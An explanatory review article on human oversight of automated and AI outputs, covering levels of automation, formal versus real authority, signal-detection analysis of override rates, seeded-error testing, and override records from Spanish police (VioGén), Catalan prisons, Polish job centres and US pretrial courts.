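# Human oversight of deployed AI outputs: how often people override models and whether they feel able to challenge them

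## What human oversight is and how much authority it can carry

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system produces and stepping in when something is wrong. Hospitals, banks, police forces and welfare offices use it as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate human activity meant to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a person who monitors a system all day with full authority to reject its outputs can still fail to provide effective oversight.

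Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used a profiling algorithm to help decide how much support each unemployed person should get. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes the scheme in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The algorithm used facts such as age, education and work history to place each job seeker in one of three categories. A client adviser could keep or change the category, and the job seeker got the support that went with the final category.

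The category the system assigns to a job seeker is its *output*, which means anything an AI system delivers for use, such as a score, a recommendation, a draft, an alert or a proposed action. The adviser is the *overseer*, the person who may accept, change, reject or stop an output while the system is in use. Moving the job seeker to a different category is an *override*, a decision that departs from the output. A *challenge* is any act that questions an output, including overriding it, asking where it came from, taking the case to a superior or reporting a fault.

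The Polish advisers formally had all the authority they needed, but the EDPS reports that they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to depart from the algorithm. The way the results appeared also made it hard to judge whether they fitted the person. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. So a file that contains the computer's category doesn't show whether the adviser agreed with it, had no time to look, or had orders to leave it alone.

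### From manual control to full automation

How much an overseer can do depends first on how much of the job is automated. The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. The table uses the simpler wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) and adds the everyday terms for the person's position.

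| Level | What the computer does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | Manual control |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
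| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

A recruiter who receives five names out of three hundred applications is working at level 3. The Polish adviser, with one suggested category on the screen, was at level 4. A coding agent, a program that writes and runs software for its user, is at level 5 if it needs the user's approval before deleting a file. A bank's fraud system that will freeze an account in ten minutes unless a clerk objects is at level 6. A spam filter that deletes mail without notifying the user is near the bottom of the table.

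Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes a great deal because an overseer who does nothing blocks everything at level 5 but approves everything at level 6.

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) uses "in the loop" for a human who approves the AI's output and "on the loop" for one who monitors the process and can intervene. In this scheme, "out of the loop" describes a design in which the person does neither. Engineers and psychologists who study automation also use the phrase for a state of mind. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the US Air Force, out-of-the-loop problems are the failures of people who are supposed to be monitoring a system but have lost track of what it is doing. An adviser who clicks "accept" two hundred times a day is in the loop by design but may have lost track in this way.

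A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and give each its own level of automation. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, software examines a head scan, marks suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding; a radiologist makes the diagnosis and decides on treatment. Analysis is heavily automated, the decision only slightly, and the action not at all. The radiologist has no recommendation to override, but the marks on the scan may well influence where he or she looks.

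Critics say such scales fix the division of labour in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders, whose case the National Academies report, answer that levels can shift during a task and that "semi-autonomous" has no definite meaning without them. The US Air Force's ground-collision system shifts levels in this way, taking over a fighter's controls only when a crash is imminent. The more serious problem for the study of oversight is that a level describes a system's design, not how people use it. Where a Polish manager had banned overrides, a level 4 system worked like a level 7 system, and the adviser only learned what the computer had decided. The EDPS cites the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements and advises organisations to treat a system as if it were acting on its own when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

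### Formal and real authority

Economists had a vocabulary for this gap before AI made it pressing. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Their model has a boss (the principal) and a subordinate (the agent) choosing among projects that all look alike until somebody investigates. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Looking costs each of them effort. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite, worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

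E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her effort. An uninformed principal does best to approve the agent's proposal, since any project she picked blind might be much worse. Real authority then rests with the agent, although the principal could overrule him at any time.

If the agent is an AI system, the formula implies that a small increase in the overseer's chance of being informed is worth B(1 − eα) per unit to the overseer, before accounting for the effort of checking. This is 0.55B for a mediocre system with, say, e = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and about 0.06B for a good one with e = 0.99 and α = 0.95. An overseer gains less from checking a better system, so a sensible overseer checks it less and more real authority passes to the system. Approving its outputs without a close look can therefore be a reasonable use of limited attention.

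The comparison has limits. Half of Aghion and Tirole's theory concerns how to keep a human subordinate motivated, which does not obviously apply to software. The payoff B also belongs to the principal, whereas the harm from a wrong category in a Polish job centre fell on the job seeker. A saving of effort that is reasonable for the overseer may therefore be bad for the person the decision concerns.

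Overload and urgency also shift real authority away from the person who formally holds it. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who wait for the finished document before they get involved and by then usually have to accept it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. A recruiter shown five of 300 candidates, for example, may choose freely among the five and never learn about the rest.

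An employer may also have reason to leave a decision with a person even where the machine would choose better. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows in a theoretical model that an employer who needs a worker to put effort into learning about the options is more likely to give that worker the decision, because people try harder when their view will count. The same employer may invest less in the AI's reliability.

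### Trusting too much and too little

So far we have treated the overseer as someone with little time who weighs the effort of checking. Real overseers also make mistakes that saving effort wouldn't justify. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output despite signs that it is wrong. It leads people to follow bad recommendations, or to miss problems because no alert sounded. A clerk who accepts a wrong score that showed no sign of being wrong has made an error, but hasn't necessarily shown automation bias.

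*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people became less willing to rely on a forecasting algorithm after watching it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. This was because they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

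*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same three authors, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they may modify its output, even slightly. This is useful for getting forecasts used, but it complicates treating the right to change an output as a safeguard, because that right can also make people more willing to go along with the algorithm.

Aversion is not the general rule, however. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, though they gave too little weight to advice of any kind. These experiments compared two advisers, whereas an overseer is often a professional and usually has to weigh the output against their own judgement, which makes them less likely to favour the algorithm. The same person can probably show both tendencies,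 relying on a system for months and then, after one embarrassing failure, overriding it when it is right.

### What automation does to skill

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument that automation undermines operators' ability to monitor a system and take over when it fails. She had chemical plants and aircraft cockpits in mind. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with those two jobs, along with any tasks they could not work out how to automate.

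Taking over requires skill that fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, but one who has spent years watching a screen may overshoot, make the process oscillate and be unable to tell whether the plant or his own clumsiness is to blame. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone summoned by an alarm has to act on minimal information.

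Monitoring is no easier. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. There is also a logical problem. The organisation installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, yet the operator has to judge whether its decisions are acceptable, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task".

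She also pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants were former manual operators, who relied on skills their successors would never acquire. The most reliable systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, might therefore require the most spending on training.

The argument about manual skill does not apply to caseworkers, who operate no physical controls, but the argument about knowledge does, because people retrieve well only what they use often. Later laboratory research, which the National Academies review, supports the general pattern, called the "lumberjack effect": more automation improves results when all goes well and worsens them when the system fails. Intermediate levels of automation leave people better informed than full automation, though generally not by enough to solve the problem. Periods of manual work do help people keep their skills, consistent with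 Bainbridge's proposal for a short period of hands-on control in every shift. But keeping people involved can also worsen performance. In an experiment she cites, operators did worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

### What an overseer needs in order to act

An overseer needs information about the case and the output, enough skill and time to judge both, a control that works, and permission to use it. Langer and colleagues describe the requirements more abstractly as power over the system, access to the relevant facts and "fitting intentions", meaning that the person wants to reduce the risks. This last requirement fails when the employer rewards something else. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff had the power to stop a wrong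 notice, but according to the EDPS, management set targets for volume and many employees passed notices on without proper review.

Meeting one requirement does not make up for missing another. For example, an explanation of the output is no use to a person who has ten seconds to read it. The time a person has for each output depends on how much they have to watch, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats it as an open question how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

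Permission is the hardest to secure in practice, although it is the easiest to write into a manual. The EDPS observes that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later proves right. Operators who wrongly accept an output can blame the machine, but a wrong override is seen as their own mistake. Differences in rank make this worse. In aviation, an "authority gradient" is a gap in standing so steep that a junior officer won't question the captain, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* applies the idea to delegating tasks to AI. Overseers who lack real permission still carry the blame, and Gaube and colleagues regard this responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it as the most critical danger of badly designed oversight.

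Assessing whether oversight is working requires knowing how often people override outputs, whether they override the right ones, and whether they feel able to. Counting overrides shows how often they happen, but judging whether they were the right ones requires some independent knowledge of which outputs were wrong. Counting decisions can't show whether people felt free to object, because the Polish adviser who agreed with the computer and the one who had orders not to change its decision both left the same category in the file.

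## What an override rate can and cannot show

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that people override. Three other quantities determine whether they override the right ones. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that overseers override) and f the false override rate (the share of correct outputs that they override). Overrides of wrong outputs make up a share ph of everything reviewed, and overrides of correct outputs make up (1 − p)f. The override rate r is their sum:

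r = ph + (1 − p)f

An organisation that knows only r has one equation with three unknowns: p, h and f. Testing the system before use may reveal p, but many combinations of h and f will still fit the equation.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Two reviewers with the same override rate can leave very different numbers of errors. For example, two reviewers might each check the same 1,000 yes-or-no loan decisions, 30 of which are wrong, and each override 30 decisions, a rate of 3%. Overriding a wrong decision corrects it, and overriding a correct one creates a new error. The first reviewer overrides exactly the 30 wrong decisions and leaves no errors. The second picks 30 at random, and on average only about one of those is wrong. About 29 of the original errors remain, and the reviewer adds about 29 new ones. The total of about 58 is nearly double the 30 errors there would have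 been without any review.

For any decision with two options, the share of errors left after review is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

Without review, the error rate would be p. Review therefore lowers it only if ph is greater than (1 − p)f, which means that more than half of all overrides have to be right. An auditor who can establish the correct answers for the overridden outputs can check this without examining the others. To find the detection rate, the auditor also has to examine accepted outputs, because they include the errors that overseers missed.

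The condition is hard to meet when errors are rare. If 30 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of wrong outputs and overrides only 5% of correct ones increases the number of errors. She corrects 24 outputs but makes about 48 correct ones wrong. She reduces the number of errors only if more than about 6% of the outputs are wrong.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that write, defend and test software, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, on the grounds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing anything. The comparison can identify such an operator, provided they have seen enough outputs for some to be wrong. It would not identify the random reviewer above, because that reviewer's override rate matches the error rate.

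The formula for remaining errors needs adjusting when there are more than two options. A Polish adviser who moved a job seeker out of the wrong category could still choose the wrong one of the other two, so ph has to be multiplied by the share of such cases in which the overseer chooses correctly. The formula also weights every error equally, though a missed bomb is far worse than a needless bag search. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the comparison is between 10ph and (1 − p)f, and the reviewer who caught 24 errors and spoiled 48 correct outputs prevents five times as much harm as they cause.

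### Ability and threshold

One reviewer may override more than another because she is better at spotting errors, or because she needs less evidence before she steps in. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people checking AI outputs. They argue that it covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, although somebody must first choose a standard of fairness.

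The theory assumes that each output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs usually give more than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, so no overseer can separate them perfectly. As *Beyond detection rate* explains in its primer on the theory, the person sets a threshold and acts when the evidence exceeds it. Two formulas recover ability and threshold from the detection rate and the false override rate:

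d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

Here d′ measures the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and c is the threshold. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The random reviewer overrides wrong and correct outputs equally often, so h equals f and d′ is zero. An overseer who raises the threshold lowers both h and f without changing d′.

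The best place for the threshold depends on how common errors are, how good the overseer is at spotting them, and what each kind of mistake costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. With bell curves of equal width, it is

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a wrong override / cost of a missed error)]

Pressure to conform changes the consequences an overseer expects from each kind of mistake. An overseer who expects blame only for wrong overrides will weigh the two kinds differently from the person the decision affects. The table shows how results change for one overseer with d′ = 2, reviewing 1,000 outputs of which 30 are wrong, when only the consequences for the overseer vary.

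| Costs to the overseer | Detection rate | False override rate | Override rate | Wrong outputs missed (of 30) | Correct outputs overridden (of 970) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed error costs ten times as much as a wrong override | 66% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 10 | 55 |
| Both cost the same | 23% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 23 | 3 |
| A wrong override costs ten times as much as a missed error | 3% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 29 | 0 |

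The overseer in the bottom row recognises errors as well as the one in the top row but lets almost all of them through. Training in how to spot errors would do little for this person, who has reason to keep quiet about them. The number of errors alone is a poor basis for comparing the rows. The middle row has the fewest in total, 26 against 65 in the top row, but if a missed error really does ten times the harm, the top row is the best of the three for the people affected.

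Experiments have found thresholds moving in this way, though under much milder influences than a manager's disapproval. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers saw a verdict with each pair and were told that it came from a computer or from another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the verdicts gave no clue to the right answer. People mistook two different faces for the same person 25% of the time when the verdict was "same person" and 17% of the time when it was "different people". Their threshold for declaring a match was 0.05 with the "same person" verdict and 0.27 with "different people", while the estimates of d′ (1.24 and 1.38) had overlapping margins of error.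 The supposed source of the verdict made no difference.

Nobody in that experiment had anything to lose by disagreeing, so it doesn't show how strong the effect of a hostile manager would be. A shift in threshold is also not always a fault. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives the best behaviour for a person working with a classifier, which is to use one threshold for cases the system flags and another for cases it doesn't. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leaning towards acceptance helps people when the AI is more accurate than they are and hurts them when it is less accurate. A shift is a problem when it is larger than the system's accuracy and the consequences of errors justify.

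Accuracy figures can hide such a shift. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles in which they had to judge whether a theme was present. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in d′, which measures how well people can tell when the theme is present. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people working alone, and those who received a plain recommendation, or one with an explanation, lowered their threshold further as the session went on. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as the unaided group. Knowing more about the task improved people's ability to judge the puzzles but did not keep their thresholds from shifting. The thresholds of AI overseers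 can shift too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that longer accounts of how an answer was reached made some language models reject more correct work, though they still caught nearly every error.

### When nobody can see the right answer

Outcomes often cannot show whether the person or the model was right, because the decision determines whether there is an outcome to observe. A bank can wait to see which borrowers default, but if a judge detains a defendant whom a risk score rated as safe, nobody finds out whether that defendant would have reoffended. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which the true answer is available only for people who received certain decisions.

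The gap mainly affects cautious overrides. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain will find out in time if that was a mistake, but a judge who detains a defendant against a recommendation to release never will. The same is true of a lender who turns down an applicant the model approved, or a recruiter who rejects a recommended candidate. Where people mostly override in the cautious direction, the records contain almost no evidence about whether the overrides were right.

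Differences between decision-makers can partly make up for the missing outcomes. In a court that assigns cases to judges more or less at random, a lenient judge might release 90% of defendants and a strict one 80%. Researchers can start with the people the lenient judge released, let an algorithm remove the riskiest until 80% of the original caseload remains, and compare the reoffending rate of those left with that of the people the strict judge released. Researchers who applied this method to bail data in 2017 found that algorithms could outperform some judges. The method can only test additional detentions, because there is no record of what the people the lenient judge detained would have done if released.

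Agreement between experts makes this problem worse. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that when a case looks obvious to every human and their decision would hide the outcome, the case never enters the labelled data. If all the judges in a court would detain a certain kind of defendant, the court cannot learn from its own records whether they are all mistaken.

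Statistical adjustment is also limited because the decision-maker may know things the data do not contain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data then generally support a range of possible answers. To get a single figure, researchers have to assume that among people with the same recorded facts, the decision was unrelated to how things would have turned out, and that people of every recorded type had some chance of release. The first assumption is hard to justify in human oversight, since one reason to involve a person is that they may notice something the system did not.

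Even a visible outcome may not show that an output was wrong. Some defendants with a true 10% chance of reoffending will reoffend, even though their "low risk" scores were correct.

### Measuring the detection rate

The most direct way to measure h is with seeded errors, which are wrong outputs that a tester inserts without the overseer's knowledge. Airports have long tested X-ray screeners in a similar way. Software adds pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts. It then identifies the image as fake and removes it so that the screener can inspect the bag again. An organisation seeding errors into AI outputs would likewise have to remove each one before anybody acted on it. Airport screeners check luggage rather than an AI's work, but theirs is the best-studied case of measuring detection this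 way on the job.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who caught more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But screeners scored higher on the projected images than in the covert tests, so we should not expect someone who catches 90% of the fakes to catch 90% of real threats. One reason may be that some fakes are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), professional screeners rated a sample, and 34% of the images showed visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Seeding also makes threats more common, which by itself encourages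 people to look for them. The measured h therefore applies to a workplace with seeding, and may fall if the seeding stops.

Planting errors in a model's outputs measures how often people catch errors (h) but not how often they reject correct outputs (f). A baggage screener who stopped every bag would score 100% on such a test. Buser and colleagues had no usable figures for false alarms, so they could not separate screeners' ability to detect a problem from their threshold for reporting one. A complete test also includes outputs that the tester knows to be correct, and it records both what people noticed and what they did. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts disagreed with 44% of planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos but rarely changed their own ratings.

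A seeded test also has to be large enough. If an overseer's true detection rate is one half and the test contains n seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With 50 seeded errors, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so someone who catches 25 of them may have a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to 64%. Halving that margin takes 200 errors. If an overseer handles 1,000 outputs a month and one in a hundred is seeded, meeting 50 errors takes five months and meeting 200 takes 20 months. Organisations can pool results to get there faster, but the pooled rate describes the team and not any one person. Even an overseer who catches all 50 could have a true miss rate of about 6%.

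Ranking overseers against each other is a separate task. Buser and colleagues found that roughly 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. As average scores rose towards the maximum and screeners became harder to tell apart, the same reliability required 189 images. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

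The false override rate, f, takes even more data to estimate. If f is 5%, estimating it to within one point takes more than 1,800 outputs known to be correct. This precision matters because f applies to every correct output, and most outputs are correct. With 30 errors in 1,000 outputs, being wrong about f by one point changes the expected number of remaining errors by nearly 10, while being wrong about h by 14 points changes it by about 4.

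An organisation can study real errors by having a qualified person decide a random sample of cases, without seeing the AI's output or the first overseer's decision, and comparing the results. The sample has to include accepted outputs as well as overridden ones. Second reviewers also make mistakes. If the AI is wrong on 3% of yes-or-no decisions and the reviewer on 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated, most of their disagreements will come from reviewer errors. Somebody has to settle the disagreements before any count as AI errors, ideally a panel that doesn't know which answer came from the AI.

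*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a variant in which the overseer records a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, which shows how often people give way. If an overseer's initial judgement differed from 8% of outputs but she overrode only 1% of all outputs, she changed her mind in most of the cases where they differed. She may have had good reason, but a count of overrides would not show those initial disagreements. The procedure takes extra time and changes the job from checking an answer to producing one, so its results may not carry over to overseers who see the AI's output first.

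Randomly showing or withholding an AI's output can measure how much it changes what people decide. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release people awaiting trial. Court staff gave the judge a risk score and a recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit, and withheld them otherwise. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released about 75% of defendants on a signed promise to return, without cash bail, whether or not the score was available. So this judge's agreement with a recommendation does not establish that the recommendation caused the decision. The trial identifies the effect of showing the score, but not h or f, because they depend on unobserved outcomes. The researchers needed further assumptions to assess which decisions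 were right, and they tested how much their results depended on those assumptions.

### Reading a falling override rate

When overrides decline from one year to the next, managers may conclude that the system has improved or that staff have stopped checking. The table below starts with the overseer from the top row of the earlier table, who overrides 7.4% of outputs, and shows three changes that would each lower the rate to about 2%. All figures are per 1,000 outputs.

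| | Wrong outputs | Detection rate | Override rate | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 66% | 7.4% | 10 | 55 |
| Better model | 10 | 44% | 2.0% | 6 | 16 |
| Better-fitted threshold | 30 | 36% | 2.0% | 19 | 9 |
| Less attention | 30 | 17% | 1.9% | 25 | 14 |

In the second row, the developer has cut errors by two thirds, and the overseer, knowing this, asks for more evidence before overriding. In the third row, the overseer used to override too readily and has since raised the threshold. If a missed error is only about twice as bad as a wrong override, the old threshold did more harm than having no review, and the new one is an improvement even though the detection rate has fallen. In the last row, the overseer reads one output in four and accepts the rest without reading them.

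A drop in the detection rate therefore doesn't prove that oversight has got worse, and a test with 50 seeded errors could not reliably distinguish 44% from 36% anyway. Knowing f as well helps identify the last row, because measured ability falls to about 1.2 there but stays at 2 in the second and third. Telling the second row from the third requires a new estimate of p, and blind second judgements are the natural way to get one.

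The explanations can also be true together. A better model gives people less reason to check it, as Aghion and Tirole's formula implied, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026) finds that checking is worthwhile only above a certain error rate. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms when targets were common, which suggests that overseers will miss a larger share of a model's errors as those errors become rarer. An organisation that has measured its overseers' detection rate will therefore have to measure it again after a model upgrade.

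## Override records from police, prisons, courts, welfare offices and hospitals

Police forces, prisons, courts, welfare agencies and hospitals have used automated scores and alerts for years, and researchers have used their records to measure how often staff depart from those outputs. The rates range from about 5% to almost 99%. Some of that variation may reflect how carefully people review the outputs, but much of it comes from differences in who may override, in which direction, and what the organisation counts as an override.

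Most of these systems are simpler than what people now call AI. A drug-allergy alert follows rules that someone wrote, such as "warn the doctor if the file lists an allergy to this drug". A statistical formula adds up points for facts about a case, using weights that researchers estimated from past cases. A learned model takes its patterns from training data, although the simplest ones look much like statistical formulas. Advanced learned models are rare in criminal justice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on risk scores in courts and could identify only one such model in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

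### Police protection in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form with her and enters the answers into a system called VioGén. The system uses a statistical formula that adds up the weighted answers to estimate how likely the man is to attack again, then compares the total with a set of cut-offs to assign a risk level. That level determines what the police do next. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), a woman at the lowest levels gets occasional discreet checks, while one at the highest may get an alarm button or a guard on her house.

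Officers may raise the level but not lower it. The current protocol, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), keeps this rule and lets officers raise a level when they see signs of danger that the form does not cover.

Spanish police seem to override VioGén's risk levels rarely. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases. At one point it instead gives the figure as 95% of officers, which would mean that the other 5% could have made all the changes. The figure comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and the system has changed a good deal since. Between 2015 and 2021, the share of active cases at the lowest level fell from 68% to 45%, and the share at medium risk doubled from about 6% to 12%. Officers have less reason to raise a level when the system starts from a higher one. The ministry has since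 abolished the lowest level, and Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reports that it is preparing another protocol for the next government to launch.

The 5% covers only increases, because officers cannot lower a level. When an officer thinks a level is too high, the file looks the same as if the officer had agreed with it. Officers can also influence the result through the form they fill in. Under the current protocol, they may complete it as often as they need to before the case goes to court, and only the last version counts. An officer who finds the level too low could therefore revise the answers until the system produces a higher one, without this being recorded as an override.

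Raising a level also uses police time. The developers set the cut-offs partly so that the number of women at each level would match the protection the police could provide. Officers who can't provide the protection a case requires have to take it to somebody who can assign more staff. Eticas cites research from 2020 in which officers relied more on the automatic level when the pandemic increased their workload. It had no data on how this affected the women.

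Killings have followed when police accepted a risk rating that was too low. In February 2018 a woman in Castellón reported threats from her husband, and VioGén rated the risk as low. Partly because of that rating, a judge refused to bar him from seeing their two daughters, and seven months later he killed both girls. In Madrid in 2022, police accepted a low rating for Lobna Hemid and sent her home, and her husband later killed her, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

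Cases like these can't show how well officers override the score in general, but the ratings of women who were killed give some evidence about the score itself. AlgorithmWatch reports that of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker, 14 had been rated at one of the two lowest levels. About 94% of all active cases in 2015 were also at those levels, which suggests that the score at that time was poor at identifying who would be killed. Fifteen deaths are too few to be sure, and protection may have saved some of the women with higher ratings. The score is better at predicting further assaults, which is what its developers designed it to do.

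Researchers would have to compare what happened to women whose level an officer raised with what would have happened otherwise to find out whether officers raise the right cases. Because a raised level brings more protection, the record can't show whether a woman wasn't attacked because the protection worked or because the officer was wrong to worry.

### Prisons and job centres

Catalonia's prisons have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009, according to Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each inmate every six months and enter what they find. A statistical formula then rates the inmate's risk of reoffending, and of four other outcomes such as self-harm, as low, medium or high. The ratings inform decisions on parole, short leave and transfers. About a hundred "validators" check whether each rating fits the information their colleagues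 entered, and they may judge it too high or too low.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, an official at the Catalan justice department, as saying that the algorithm's result matches the validators' "in 95% of cases, if not more". That implies an override rate of at most about 5%, but the figure is an official's estimate from an interview, not a published count. It also covers only the risk rating. Camps stressed that a low rating does not guarantee release and a high one does not prevent it, so a prison board could accept every rating and still decide parole independently.

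Validators who changed 5% of ratings could have corrected at most about one in eight of the ratings that did not match the outcome, even if every change was right. This rough limit is based on a 2014 official report, which showed that RisCanvi had rated 77% of the inmates who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the predictions of reoffending were wrong. (AlgorithmWatch describes the 77% as the share of higher-risk inmates who reoffended, but that would contradict the 82%.) Together these figures imply that about 11% of inmates reoffended and that rating and outcome disagreed for roughly 40% of all inmates.

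That is less bad than it sounds, because a medium rating isn't necessarily wrong when the inmate stays out of trouble, and the department has adjusted the cut-offs since 2014. But the validators disagree too rarely to correct much, so the quality of the ratings depends almost entirely on the formula and the staff who supply its inputs.

In Poland's profiling of the unemployed, some managers discouraged or banned overrides, so a low override rate would not necessarily mean that advisers agreed with the algorithm. Comparing offices would be more useful than a national count of changed categories, which would mix offices where advisers were free to disagree with offices where they were not. If two towns had similar job seekers, but advisers in one changed one category in twenty and advisers in the other changed none over several years, the most likely explanation would be local orders or habits.

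### Judges and risk scores in the United States

American judges have more freedom. In many courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a score for the defendant's risk of missing a court date or committing a crime, but may be more lenient or more severe than the score suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found high rates of override across several studies. In the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges who saw the score departed from its recommendation 30% of the time.

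Kentucky shows how much can depend on which risk scores judges override. Its judges see a score when they decide on bail, and reformers expected this to keep many more people out of jail. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises two studies of Kentucky. Stevenson found that detention fell much less than reformers had hoped. Albright found that the gap in detention between Black and white defendants grew after the scores were introduced, because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

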